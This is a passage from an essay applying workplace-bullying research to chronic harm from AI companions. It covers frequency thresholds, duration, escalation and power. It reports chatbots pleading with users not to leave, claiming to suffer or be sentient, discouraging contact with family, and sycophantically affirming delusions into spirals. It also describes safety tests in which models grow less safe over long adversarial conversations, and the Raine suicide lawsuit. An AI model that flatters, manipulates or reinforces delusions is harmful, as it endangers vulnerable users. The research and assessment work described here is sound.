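The weekly threshold has better evidence behind it than the six-month minimum. Lange, Burr and colleagues (2019), in *Workplace bullying and depressive symptoms among employees in Germany*, followed 2,172 employees for five years. In 2011 and 2012, interviewers asked the employees whether they frequently felt that co-workers or superiors unjustly criticized, hassled or showed them up in front of others. Those who said yes estimated how often this had happened in the last six months. In 2017 the same people filled in a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms.

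The table gives the results for bullying by anyone at work. "Occasional" means monthly or less. An odds ratio compares the odds of depressive symptoms in one group with the odds among people who reported no bullying, so 1 means no difference. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Bullying at the start | Share with depressive symptoms after five years | Odds ratio, adjusted for gender, age and occupation | Odds ratio, also adjusted for depressive symptoms at the start |
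|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Occasional | 13% | 1.62 (1.05–2.50) | 1.27 (0.80–2.02) |
| At least weekly | 22% | 3.06 (1.97–4.75) | 1.71 (1.04–2.82) |

The risk rises with frequency, as expected if the acts do harm by accumulating. After the last adjustment, only weekly bullying is still clearly associated with later symptoms. Lange and colleagues conclude that "at least weekly" is a proper cut-off for identifying groups at risk, but they also advise against reducing exposure to a simple yes or no. Their data support that advice, since the intervals for occasional and weekly bullying overlap, and both kinds predicted later symptoms among the 2,010 people who had no depressive symptoms at the start. The study's three categories are enough to show that more frequent bullying is worse, but not that harm begins at once a week.

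Lange and colleagues also looked for an effect of duration. Their main analysis used only the bullying that employees reported at the first interview, so they repeated it on the 1,627 people who had stayed in the same job, assuming these people had been exposed for longer. In this group, the fully adjusted odds ratio was 2.93 for weekly bullying by co-workers, compared with 2.50 in the whole sample, and 2.33 for weekly bullying by superiors, compared with 1.55. This fits the idea that longer exposure does more harm, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals are wide and some people in the group may have stayed after the bullying had ended. The group also excludes people who left their jobs because of bullying, who may have been among the worst affected.

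### Which came first

Adjusting for depressive symptoms at the start cut the odds ratio for weekly bullying from 3.06 to 1.71. The researchers made this adjustment because depression may itself lead to reports of bullying, a problem called reverse causation. Depressed people may be easier to bully, and they may also judge their colleagues' behaviour more harshly and report more of it. The adjustment reduces this problem by comparing people who were equally depressed at the start to see whether those who reported bullying did worse afterwards.

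Tsuno (2022), in *Do personal resilience, coping styles, and social support prevent future psychological distress*, surveyed 2,036 Japanese civil servants twice, one year apart, and found almost no association between bullying and later distress after accounting for distress at the start. Tsuno measured the association with a standardized coefficient, which is the difference in distress, in standard deviations, that goes with one standard deviation more bullying. The coefficient was 0.24 at first, 0.19 after accounting for social support and resilience, and 0.01 when the analysis also included distress at the start. Earlier distress predicted later distress well.

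This doesn't show that bullying is harmless, because the method detects only harm added after the first survey. Suppose a man's colleagues had been bullying him for two years by the time of the first survey, and he was already depressed. A year later he is just as depressed. The adjustment means he is compared with someone who was equally depressed at the start for some other reason. The two still don't differ after a year, so none of his depression is counted as an effect of the bullying. Lange and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, since bullying before the first interview may have caused some of the symptoms they adjusted for.

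The two studies also measured bullying differently. Tsuno used the total NAQ-R score, which averaged about 26. The lowest possible score is 22, so most of these civil servants had experienced very little bullying. If harm comes mainly from frequent acts, this sample would contain few people who show it. Lange and colleagues separated the 140 employees who reported weekly bullying from everyone else. They cite two Scandinavian studies with shorter follow-ups that found odds ratios above 8 for frequent bullying, but only six bullied people in one study and nine in the other became depressed, so these figures are very uncertain.

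Lange and colleagues recommend surveying people at least three times. The clearest case of bullying preceding depression would be someone who is neither bullied nor depressed at the first survey, bullied but not depressed at the second, and depressed at the third. The same design would suit studies of chatbots, because lonely people may turn to a companion, just as depressed workers may attract or report more bullying. A study that begins with established users would miss the effects of their first months of use.

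### A single severe act

Every rule so far excludes an act that happens only once, but many authorities outside research don't. Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers, states in *What bullying is* that bullying may be "a regular pattern of behaviour or a one-off incident". *Legal Definitions of Workplace Bullying from Around the World* contains several Canadian examples. Manitoba includes a single instance "so serious that it has a lasting, harmful effect". In Newfoundland, harassment normally involves a series of incidents, but one is enough if a reasonable person would consider it egregious. New Zealand does not count a single incident as bullying, though it advises employers not to ignore one.

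Some of this disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. A worker who calls Acas after a frightening encounter needs help that day, so a threshold of weekly incidents over six months would not suit an adviser. A researcher counting workers who face sustained mistreatment has reason to exclude that encounter. Researchers still relax the rule for grave acts. The Norwegian team considered its looser count appropriate for sexual harassment, threats and violence because these may happen rarely or only once.

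Some chatbot replies are just as grave, such as Replika's advice to the user who planned to die the next day. Safety tests that grade replies one at a time are well suited to catching them. The simplest solution is to respond to any grave act immediately and reserve frequency rules for milder ones. A pattern-based rule expanded to cover both would work less well for each.

A single act can have a lasting effect. A man whose colleague threatens him once, and who then works beside that colleague for a year, may spend perhaps 200 days in fear. Manitoba's wording covers him because it considers how long the effect lasts, whereas Leymann considered how long the acts continue. Similarly, if an AI companion with memory once told a user that it suffers whenever the app is closed, the user might feel guilty at every goodbye for months, even if the companion never mentioned it again. A count of negative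 acts would include only that one statement, so an assessor would have to read what the user wrote afterwards, or ask the user, to find the harm.

### How heavy use changes the count

Weekly rules work tolerably well in offices and factories because colleagues tend to see each other on a similar number of days, which gives most bullies about the same number of chances each week. Chatbot users may have two conversations in a week or fifty, and this affects every frequency rule.

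Suppose that a chatbot performs a negative act, such as hinting that it will be lonely without the user, in 2% of conversations, each independent of the others. The chance of encountering the act at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Someone who has five conversations a day, or 35 a week, has a 51% chance of encountering it in a given week. Someone who has two conversations a week has a 4% chance, even though the chatbot behaves the same way toward both users. For the light user to face the same weekly risk as the heavy one, the chatbot would have to perform the act in about 30% of their conversations, fifteen times as often.

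The next table applies several rules to these two people over 26 weeks, or about six months.

| Measure | 35 conversations a week | Two conversations a week |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per conversation | 2% | 2% |
| Expected number of acts in 26 weeks | 18 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one act in a given week | 51% | 4% |
| Chance of meeting two different acts in a given week, each with a 2% rate | 26% | 0.2% |
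| Chance of at least one act in 13 or more of the 26 weeks | 61% | Practically none |
| Chance of at least one act in all 26 weeks | About 1 in 47 million | Practically none |

A weekly criterion that literally requires an act every week is useless here, because even the heavy user, who can expect 18 acts in six months, will almost certainly have a week without one. Workers who tick "weekly" on a questionnaire are rounding, but a computer would apply the rule to a log exactly. A usable rule has to tolerate gaps, for example by requiring an act in at least half of the weeks. The heavy user meets that condition more often than not.

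Requiring a second act, as Mikkelsen and Einarsen did, increases the effect of usage. In a given week, the heavy user is about 13 times as likely as the light user to encounter one act, but about 160 times as likely to encounter two different ones. The stricter rule would therefore select people largely for how much they talk to the chatbot.

A count, unlike a rate, measures a person's total exposure, which is what matters if harm depends on the total dose. The heavy user heard 18 pleas, and it would be odd to treat them as equivalent to one plea because 892 other conversations contained none. But a count alone can't distinguish a chatbot that rarely misbehaves toward a heavy user from one that constantly misbehaves toward an occasional user, and a developer would need to respond differently to each.

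A rate makes that distinction and allows fair comparisons between products, but it depends on what the assessor divides by. If the heavy user also starts asking the same chatbot for 35 recipes a week, the rate per conversation falls by half while the number of pleas stays the same. It is better to divide by opportunities, which for pleas to stay are the times the user tried to leave. De Freitas and colleagues calculated their rates for manipulative farewells this way. Rates are also unreliable for people who rarely use the chatbot. The light user has a 35% chance of meeting no act at all in six months, in which case an assessor who looked only at that user's log would conclude that the chatbot had done nothing wrong.

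The calculation assumes that acts are spread evenly, but real ones probably aren't. Akpinar and colleagues found that pleas to stay tended to follow one another closely in the conversations they examined. If all 18 of the heavy user's pleas came in one fortnight, a weekly rule would register only two weeks. Leymann would have excluded that as a temporary conflict. For a chatbot, whether to exclude it depends on the effect, since a fortnight of pressure may change nothing or may lead the user to cancel a holiday.

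An assessor should keep more than one of these measures, because the count and the number of affected weeks describe what happened to a person, while the rate per opportunity, averaged over many people, describes the product.

### What trials of chatbots can show

Randomized trials avoid reverse causation because they assign chatbots at random. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran one of the largest, with 981 people over four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of them. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever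 condition they were in.

The trial compared voices and topics, and everyone in it used a chatbot, so the null result can't show whether using one at all is better or worse than not using one. Participants chose how much to talk, so the association with heavier use is open to the same objection as the unadjusted figures from Germany.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games without a chatbot. Overall, the companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. De Freitas and colleagues found that companions relieve loneliness, and in one of their experiments the relief recurred over a week of daily use. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the least reassuring of these studies, because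 participants shifted slightly toward a sycophantic AI for advice.

Each of these trials lasted less than a fifth of Leymann's six months, and some people spend far more than ten minutes a day with a companion. The trials give good reason to doubt that moderate use quickly makes most people lonelier, but they provide very little information about someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night for months. An average over several hundred people could also hide serious harm to a few, just as a survey of a whole workforce reveals little about the one repairman whom everyone mocks.

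### How long a period?

With so little evidence, the choice of a period for chatbots has to depend on the harm. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study changed where they preferred to go for advice within three weeks, and the change appeared early. A person's coworkers take longer than that to stop inviting them out. If one period applied to every harm, six months would detect the change in advice preferences very late, and three weeks would miss the loss of invitations.

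Researchers could examine four weeks at a time and check whether the same act recurs in several successive periods, though none of these studies proposes this. Four weeks is close to the point when the interviewed professionals saw serious stress reactions. It is also the length of the trial by Fang and colleagues, so researchers could compare a user's record with its results. Counting the successive periods would measure duration directly. One four-week period with the act might prompt a closer look, while three or four in a row would be evidence of a lasting pattern.

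Four weeks gives an assessor 140 conversations from the heavy user in the earlier example but only eight from the light user, who would need 70 weeks to produce as many. Eight conversations are too few for the presence or absence of an act to mean much. For light users, the period should probably run until there are enough conversations to judge, even if that takes most of a year. The delay is less harmful than it would be for a heavy user, because someone who meets the act once in six months is unlikely to be suffering from its repetition.

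### Relationships with no natural end

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes the absence of natural endpoints among the traits that could make AI companions harmful. Many bad relationships between people end without anyone deciding to end them, because friends move away and colleagues retire or change jobs. An AI companion doesn't leave in these ways, so if it is bad for someone, the exposure can continue until the user stops it.

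Knox and colleagues call their account of how such traits lead to harm speculative, and the claim is about what the products permit, not how long people stay. Research on workers offers some indirect support. Bullying by superiors was more clearly associated with depression among people who had stayed in their jobs, and Lange and colleagues suggest that changing jobs partly prevents or weakens the harm. If leaving protects workers, a relationship that nothing interrupts could be riskier. But deleting an app is far easier than finding another job, at least for someone who isn't strongly attached.

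Companion relationships can also end abruptly when the company changes or closes the product, which Knox and colleagues list as another harmful trait. This is compatible with the complaint that the relationships lack endings, since a user can be harmed both by a sudden ending that someone else chose and by the lack of an ending when one would help.

Companion use has no set endpoint, so anyone who continues long enough will meet a six-month duration criterion, including the many people who come to no harm. Duration should therefore be measured from the first negative act to the last. If a user has five contented years with a chatbot and then seven weeks of pressure, the exposure lasts seven weeks.

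### New models and other apps

Duration is harder to establish when the chatbot changes. Companies replace the model behind a product every few months, often under the same name, and the replacement may behave differently. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. People also move between apps, and some use several at once. If the count restarts with each model or app, a user could experience the same act every week for a year without reaching six months with any one of them.

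Workplace research has dealt with a version of this problem, because mobbing often involves several people. Leymann's definition covers acts by "one or a number of persons", and in Leif's case more and more workmates joined in. The definition applies even if none of them mocked him every week. Researchers count what happens to the target, and Sischka (2018) notes that most standard questionnaires don't ask how many aggressors there were.

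Counting bullying separately by source can hide a pattern. The German interviewers asked about co-workers and superiors in separate questions. A man humiliated by his colleagues every second Monday and by his boss on the Mondays between would be humiliated every week, but his truthful answers would fall below the weekly threshold on both questions. Bullying from two sources may also be worse than bullying from one. Of the 24 employees who reported weekly bullying by both co-workers and superiors, nine (38%) had depressive symptoms five years later, compared with about a quarter of those who reported it from either source. The group is too small for this to be more than weak evidence.

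By this reasoning, a pattern continues through a model update or a change of app as long as the same kind of act continues. Suppose a woman's companion spends three months discouraging her from seeing her sister. She then moves to another app, pastes in the old character's description and a summary of their history, and the new companion does the same. After three months on the new app, she has experienced six months of the pattern, although each company's app accounts for only half of it. If the new companion doesn't discourage her from seeing her sister, the pattern has ended, even if she still calls the character by the same name.

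In the mobbing case, Leif's workmates knew about each other and were joining in a shared activity, whereas two chatbots from different companies usually have no information about each other. The user may be the connection between their replies, bringing the same requests and instructions to both. This matters little for how much exposure the user has had, but a great deal for who should answer for it. A company can reasonably object to a classification that rests mostly on another company's replies. An assessor should therefore count acts across everything the person uses and record which model produced each one, so that a rise or fall in the rate after an update can be traced to the version responsible.

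## Escalation

When Leif demanded that his workmates stop joking about his accent, they joked more and in new ways. Escalation can take three forms. Acts can become more frequent, as when a colleague who mocked someone every Friday starts doing it every day. They can become more severe, as when the colleague moves from mocking the person's accent to mocking their intelligence. They can also change in kind, as when the colleague stops mocking the person and starts making false complaints about them to the manager. A change in kind is an escalation only if the new kind is worse, since a bully who switches from insults to assigning dull work may be losing interest.

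Dates are enough to show that acts are becoming more frequent, but showing that they are becoming more serious requires someone to rank them by severity. If the assistant in the earlier example had gone from defending the tired woman's quiet evenings twice a week to defending them every night, a count would show the increase. The count would not change if the assistant had kept to twice a week but moved from "resting is fine" to "your colleagues only drain you", even though the replies had become worse.

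### From a first conflict to expulsion

Leymann described four phases in which a case worsens. It starts with a conflict, usually about work, and he supposed this phase is short. Leymann thought the conflict in Leif's case arose because workmates envied Leif's wages. Colleagues then begin to stigmatize the person, for example by spreading rumours or refusing to talk. In the third phase, management steps in and tends to take over the colleagues' prejudices. People around the target see defensive behaviour and conclude that the target's personality is the problem. The last phase is expulsion from working life through long sick leave, degrading tasks, a post with no work attached or psychiatric treatment.

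These phases escalate mostly in the number of people involved and the damage to the target. The acts don't have to become crueller, and a manager who moves someone to simpler work may mean well. Leymann expected the first two phases to look the same in every culture and the last two to depend on a country's labour law and social security. The later phases don't apply to chatbots, because a user has no personnel department to face. Slow harm from a chatbot also need not begin with a quarrel.

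### End state or continuum

Leymann held that a person either is or is not a victim of mobbing. He based this view on his own questionnaire, which he said was good at separating mobbed employees from others. That is weak support, because a test can separate two groups even when what it measures varies by degree, as a thermometer does with feverish and healthy people. Einarsen and his co-authors instead placed bullying on a continuum from occasional negative behaviour to severe victimization.

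*Levels of workplace bullying and escalation* attributes the dispute mainly to different views about what should be called "bullying". The dispute also involves the factual question of whether harm rises gradually or jumps at some threshold. In the German figures, depressive symptoms climbed with the frequency of bullying, which looks more like a gradual rise.

The Swedish researchers divided the continuum into levels using workers' NAQ-R scores, the number of negative acts each worker experienced at least weekly, and whether the worker called the experience bullying. They took two cut-off scores, 33 and 45, from Norwegian research. They then looked for each act's "onset", the lowest level at which the share of workers reporting it weekly differed significantly from zero.

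| Level | NAQ-R score | Weekly acts | Worker calls it bullying | Acts with their onset here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bullying | 33 or more | None | Not required | None |
| Incipient | 33 or more | 1–2 | Not required | Three, all about work, such as withheld information |
| Ongoing | 33 or more | 3 or more | Not required | Six, four about work and two about the person (exclusion and gossip) |
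| Severe | 45 or more | 3 or more | At least now and then | Nine, seven of them about the person, such as humiliation and insults |
| Extreme | 45 or more | 3 or more | At least weekly | Three, two about the person and one physically intimidating |

The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they acknowledge that the survey can't confirm the sequence the table suggests, in which a worker first gets too much work, then becomes the subject of gossip and finally faces open insults. The workers who reported insults were different people from those who reported only overwork, and nobody knows whether the insulted workers had gone through a stage of overwork first. The same table could appear even if no worker ever moved from one level to another, because overwork is common and shows up among people with modest scores, whereas weekly humiliation is rare and shows up only among people who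 score high on almost everything.

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to observe escalation. *Levels of workplace bullying and escalation* cites Zapf and Gross, who in 2001 distinguished four courses that bullying can take and found that it steadily increased in a large majority of cases. In 2016, Kwan, Tuckey and Dollard distinguished five courses and found that they differed with the organization's climate of psychological safety. Bullying therefore seems to get worse in many cases, but not all.

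Escalation is difficult to study because targets are few and often leave their jobs or go on long sick leave before the next survey, which may come more than a year later. One team questioned naval cadets on 33 consecutive days at sea, but life aboard a ship is unusual. Dated chat logs are much better suited to studying escalation.

### Mistreatment returned in kind

One theory is that hostility grows because people retaliate with something slightly worse than they received. A rival theory is that they return about the same, to get even. Greco, Whitson and colleagues (2019) tested both in *An Eye for an Eye?*, a meta-analysis of 246 samples with 96,930 people. They graded mistreatment as minor (such as incivility), moderate (such as bullying) or severe (such as violence), and examined how strongly one party's behaviour was associated with equal or worse behaviour from the other.

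The association between one party's mistreatment and the other's was strongest when mistreatment was returned in kind, and nearly as strong when it escalated. More frequent mistreatment by one party was also associated with more frequent, equally severe mistreatment by the other, so a feud can escalate in frequency without becoming more severe. Most of the underlying studies were not experiments, so they can't establish who started it.

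Retaliation explains feuds better than it explains bullying, in which the target has trouble answering back, as Leif found. A person and a chatbot usually respond to each other with agreement rather than hostility, but agreement can escalate too.

### The feedback loop

In an invented case, a man tells an assistant that he has noticed a pattern in prime numbers, and it replies that the idea is promising. The next day he says that mathematicians may have missed something important, and the assistant helps him write to a professor. When the professor doesn't answer, the man suggests that the university is suppressing his discovery, and the assistant says that new ideas often meet resistance. Each reply endorses only a little more than the one before, but within a week the man has gone from pursuing a hobby to suspecting a conspiracy.

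Researchers call the severe form of this escalation a delusional spiral. The user discloses or asserts something, the model affirms it, and the user responds with a stronger claim for the model to affirm. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compare it to *folie à deux*, in which one person's false belief grows as another person reinforces it.

In theory, the loop can work even if the user isn't gullible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user is at risk of spiralling. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, though. Alternatively, some users may have been developing delusions anyway, with the chatbot supplying only the subject matter.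 Mehta and colleagues point out that television and radio have shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

### How models behave in long conversations

The loop requires a model that keeps affirming as the conversation goes on, and researchers can test this without putting anyone at risk. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B) in conversations with a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request. A second copy of each model played the user, and a separate classifier marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

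At the first reply, 85–100% of responses were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38–61%, and by the 51st it was 15–44%. Each figure is the share of replies that were safe at that point, so the decline means the models behaved worse later on and didn't just have more chances to fail.

While the replies kept getting worse, the simulated user's messages generally became milder, according to the classifier. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely, though they caution that a mildly worded message can still have a harmful aim. Their simulated user was also an adversary seeking the harmful answer, whereas the man with the prime numbers only wanted to know whether he was right.

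Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated vulnerable users instead. They ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. The simulated user's distress rose on a fixed schedule, from none at the start to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others in the last four turns. Each persona appeared in two versions, one distressed and deluded and the other only distressed. The models differed enormously with the deluded version:

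| Model | Turns in which the model confirmed the delusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 | Under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

Models recognized distress about equally well in both versions, but some were far less likely to direct the deluded user to help. This failure was linked to the model's accumulated acceptance of the user's premises rather than to its emotional validation. A chatbot can therefore sympathize with a frightened person without doing the damage that comes from agreeing that the neighbours are spies. The simulated users were scheduled to get worse whatever the chatbot replied, so the experiment cannot show whether the replies would have made a real person worse.

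In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 589 excerpts from real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. At each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and graded its next reply. They never added that reply to the conversation, so every model received the same user messages.

When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate at which the AI failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, by about four percentage points. That effect remained after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. The length of the history had no clear effect on sycophancy or active help with harm.

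The same test shows how easily an evaluator can overstate progress. In the original chats, 86.2% of the graded replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But the researchers had picked excerpts in which things went wrong. When they ran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original chats, on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that rate is fairer and still shows a large improvement. Other models improved less, and one version of Grok 4.20 remained at about 70%.

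### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-documented allegation of escalation in a single user's record comes from Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork.

The suit, which Tech Policy Press quotes, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. It puts the total at 377 flagged messages and calls the pattern of escalation "unmistakable". It also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

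OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) covers a November 2025 court filing in which the company argued that the full chats show ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to a December 2025 update, the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

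If the weekly figures are accurate, they show escalation in frequency, but not how much of it came from heavier use. The flags also vary in reliability. According to the suit, 181 of the 377 scored above 50% confidence and only 23 above 90%. The count of mentions is even harder to interpret, because a chatbot's replies may be much longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Someone would have to read the replies in sequence to learn whether they became more dangerous.

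A clear statement of suicidal intent calls for a response the first time, whether in December or April, so the family's case does not depend on a trend. But if the alleged figures are accurate, OpenAI's own system was already producing the kind of dated series an assessor would need to see a pattern.

As of early December 2026, no ruling on the Raines' claims appears to be public. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes other families testing in a San Francisco court whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against the company.

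### Who escalates?

Both sides of the Raine case can cite the same log, because a rising count doesn't show whether the user or the model caused the rise. Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the two influences statistically. They obtained 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

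The researchers then modelled how each delusional message changes the chance that later messages will be delusional. Its influence starts at strength β and decays at rate λ, so after *k* turns it is β × e^(−λk). The influence of several messages adds up if they come close together. They estimated β and λ separately for four paths. The strengths and averages below are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

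| Path of influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half is gone | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect vanishes almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts longer. The chatbot's influence on itself accumulates to by far the largest effect. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. A version of their statistical model in which chatbots have no influence on users fitted the data much worse.

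These results favour a feedback loop over a process driven only by the user, but they don't prove that chatbots cause delusions. A conversation about a secret message from God tends to stay on that subject, which makes neighbouring messages alike even if neither party is influencing the other. The labelling may add to this resemblance, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. The labels are also yes or no, so the analysis can detect delusional messages becoming more frequent but not the delusions becoming more extreme. All 19 people had come to harm, so the study can't show how often similar conversations end well.

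An assessor reading one person's log can start by noting who introduced each new step. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. If a man tells his companion "I think I love you" and it replies that it loves him with all its soul, the assessor would record that he introduced the romance and that the companion introduced the idea that it has a soul.

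The same study shows why the order of events matters. After messages that expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as others. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to both romance and long conversations.

An assessor can also replay the log with a different model, as in *DelusionEval*. If most other models would have questioned the professor's conspiracy where this one agreed, this model made an avoidable contribution. A replay can't show how the man would have responded to a more sceptical reply. If the model changed partway through the log, the assessor can get some indication by comparing the same user's messages before and after. If his claims grew bolder every week under one version and levelled off under the next, the earlier version is more likely to have been a cause, unless something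 else in his life changed at the same time.

Only the chatbot's behaviour can count as negative acts, so a user revealing more each week, as people do in good therapy, is not evidence of escalation. But the seriousness of a reply depends on the message it answers. "That makes sense" is harmless after "I think my boss dislikes me" and dangerous after "I think my boss is poisoning me". A chatbot can therefore escalate by giving the same approval to worse and worse statements, and an assessor who looked only at the replies would miss it.

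### Harm that never gets worse

Einarsen and his co-authors require escalation in their definition of bullying, and requiring it in a definition of chatbot harm has some merit. Many people may talk to a companion every day for years in the same contented way, and a definition that required escalation would not count this as harm.

Such a rule would also exclude the case of the woman whose assistant endorsed her quiet evenings. She became more isolated as the endorsements continued, even though they were no more frequent or emphatic at the end than at the start.

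A definition that requires escalation would miss a companion that pleads with the user at every goodbye from the first day, because its rate cannot rise above 100%. The same definition would cover a companion that pleaded at 5% of goodbyes in March and 10% in May, although the first companion puts far more pressure on its users.

The research on workers doesn't support requiring escalation either. Lange and colleagues linked weekly bullying to later depressive symptoms without asking whether the bullying was getting worse. A minority of the cases that Zapf and Gross studied did not escalate steadily, and a definition that required steady escalation would exclude those workers even though they seem to have been bullied.

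Escalation is therefore better treated as a sign of severity than as a requirement for chronic harm. It is also a reason to act sooner. If, within six weeks, a companion goes from asking a user to stay a little longer to criticizing the user's friends, nobody should wait until six months have passed to look into it.

When counts are small, chance alone can look like escalation. The heavy user in the earlier calculation would experience about three acts in four weeks. Even if the chatbot's behaviour never changed, the count would at least double from one four-week period to the next about 27% of the time, including rises from zero. An assessor should look for a rise that lasts several periods, and check that the user isn't simply talking to the chatbot more. A shift to a more serious kind of act is easier to establish. If a companion that used to say it missed the user now says it will suffer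 whenever he visits his sister, one clear instance is enough to show that something has changed.

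## Power disparity

Bullying researchers exclude conflicts between equals, so they need a way to tell when two parties are unequal. The clearest sign is rank, which gives a manager formal power to assign a subordinate tasks, refuse leave and recommend dismissal. *Does Ability to Defend Moderate the Association between Exposure to Bullying* (Nielsen, Gjerstad and colleagues, 2017) lists knowledge, experience, the support of influential people and the target's dependence on the bully as sources of informal power. This dependence may be social, physical, economic or psychological. A clerk who alone understands the payroll system, for example, has informal power over the whole office.

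Rank usually exists before the bullying starts, but informal power can also grow while it continues, as happened in Leif's case. Someone who compared Leif's power with his workmates' in the first week would have found no disparity.

A chatbot has no rank over its user, so its power can only be informal, and most of it has to develop through use.

### Two tests on Norwegian workers

If powerlessness is what makes bullying harmful, the same acts should do less harm to people who can defend themselves. Nielsen and his co-authors tested this in 2017 with a postal survey of a random sample of Norwegian employees. They analysed the answers of 739 people who had experienced at least one of nine negative acts in the previous six months, 42% of whom said they had found it difficult to defend themselves. The survey also included five questions about anxiety in the past week.

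Anxiety rose with exposure in both groups, but about twice as steeply among people who felt able to defend themselves (a standardized slope of 0.39, against 0.20 for the others). The researchers had predicted the opposite. By the study's coefficients, among people who had experienced only one act now and then, those who felt unable to defend themselves scored about 0.12 points higher on a four-point anxiety scale. This difference disappeared at high exposure, so feeling able to defend oneself seemed to protect people only when exposure was low.

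Nielsen and colleagues suggest that persistent mistreatment may be especially upsetting for confident people, because it contradicts their belief that they can handle it. They also raise a simpler possibility, that frequent bullying overwhelms almost everyone.

The finding rests on little data from the top of the scale. "High" exposure was one standard deviation above the average, roughly the score of someone who experienced two of the nine acts weekly and a third now and then. Most people who felt able to defend themselves had experienced far less than that, so the steep slope depends on a few of them. Only 46 people often had difficulty defending themselves, and the researchers combined them with a much larger group who had difficulty once in a while. The "unable" group therefore consisted mostly of people who could usually defend themselves. The survey also questioned everyone only once,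 and anxiety may make people feel defenceless.

Nielsen, Finne and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Workplace Bullying and Its Outcomes*, used a better measure of power. They asked 374 exposed employees of Oslo's child welfare service whether they had found it hard to defend themselves, felt hopeless and felt inferior to the person responsible. The 24 employees who said that someone had bullied them averaged 2.54 on a five-point scale of imbalance, and the others averaged 1.49.

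This difference arises partly because the survey, before asking about bullying, gave a definition that required the target to have difficulty defending themselves. When the researchers analysed exposure and imbalance together, exposure strongly predicted whether people called themselves victims, with an odds ratio of 12.88. The odds ratio for imbalance was 1.56 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.47), which was not statistically significant. But exposure and imbalance were closely correlated (0.63), and 24 victims are too few to separate their effects well, so the result does not rule out a real effect of power.

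The survey also asked whether people wanted to leave their jobs. Those who felt powerless tended to want to leave even if the acts were rare. Those who felt equal to the perpetrator wanted to leave more as exposure increased, and at high exposure they wanted to leave as much as those who felt powerless. Anxiety followed the same pattern, but both findings come from a single survey with few heavily exposed people.

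### Is an imbalance necessary?

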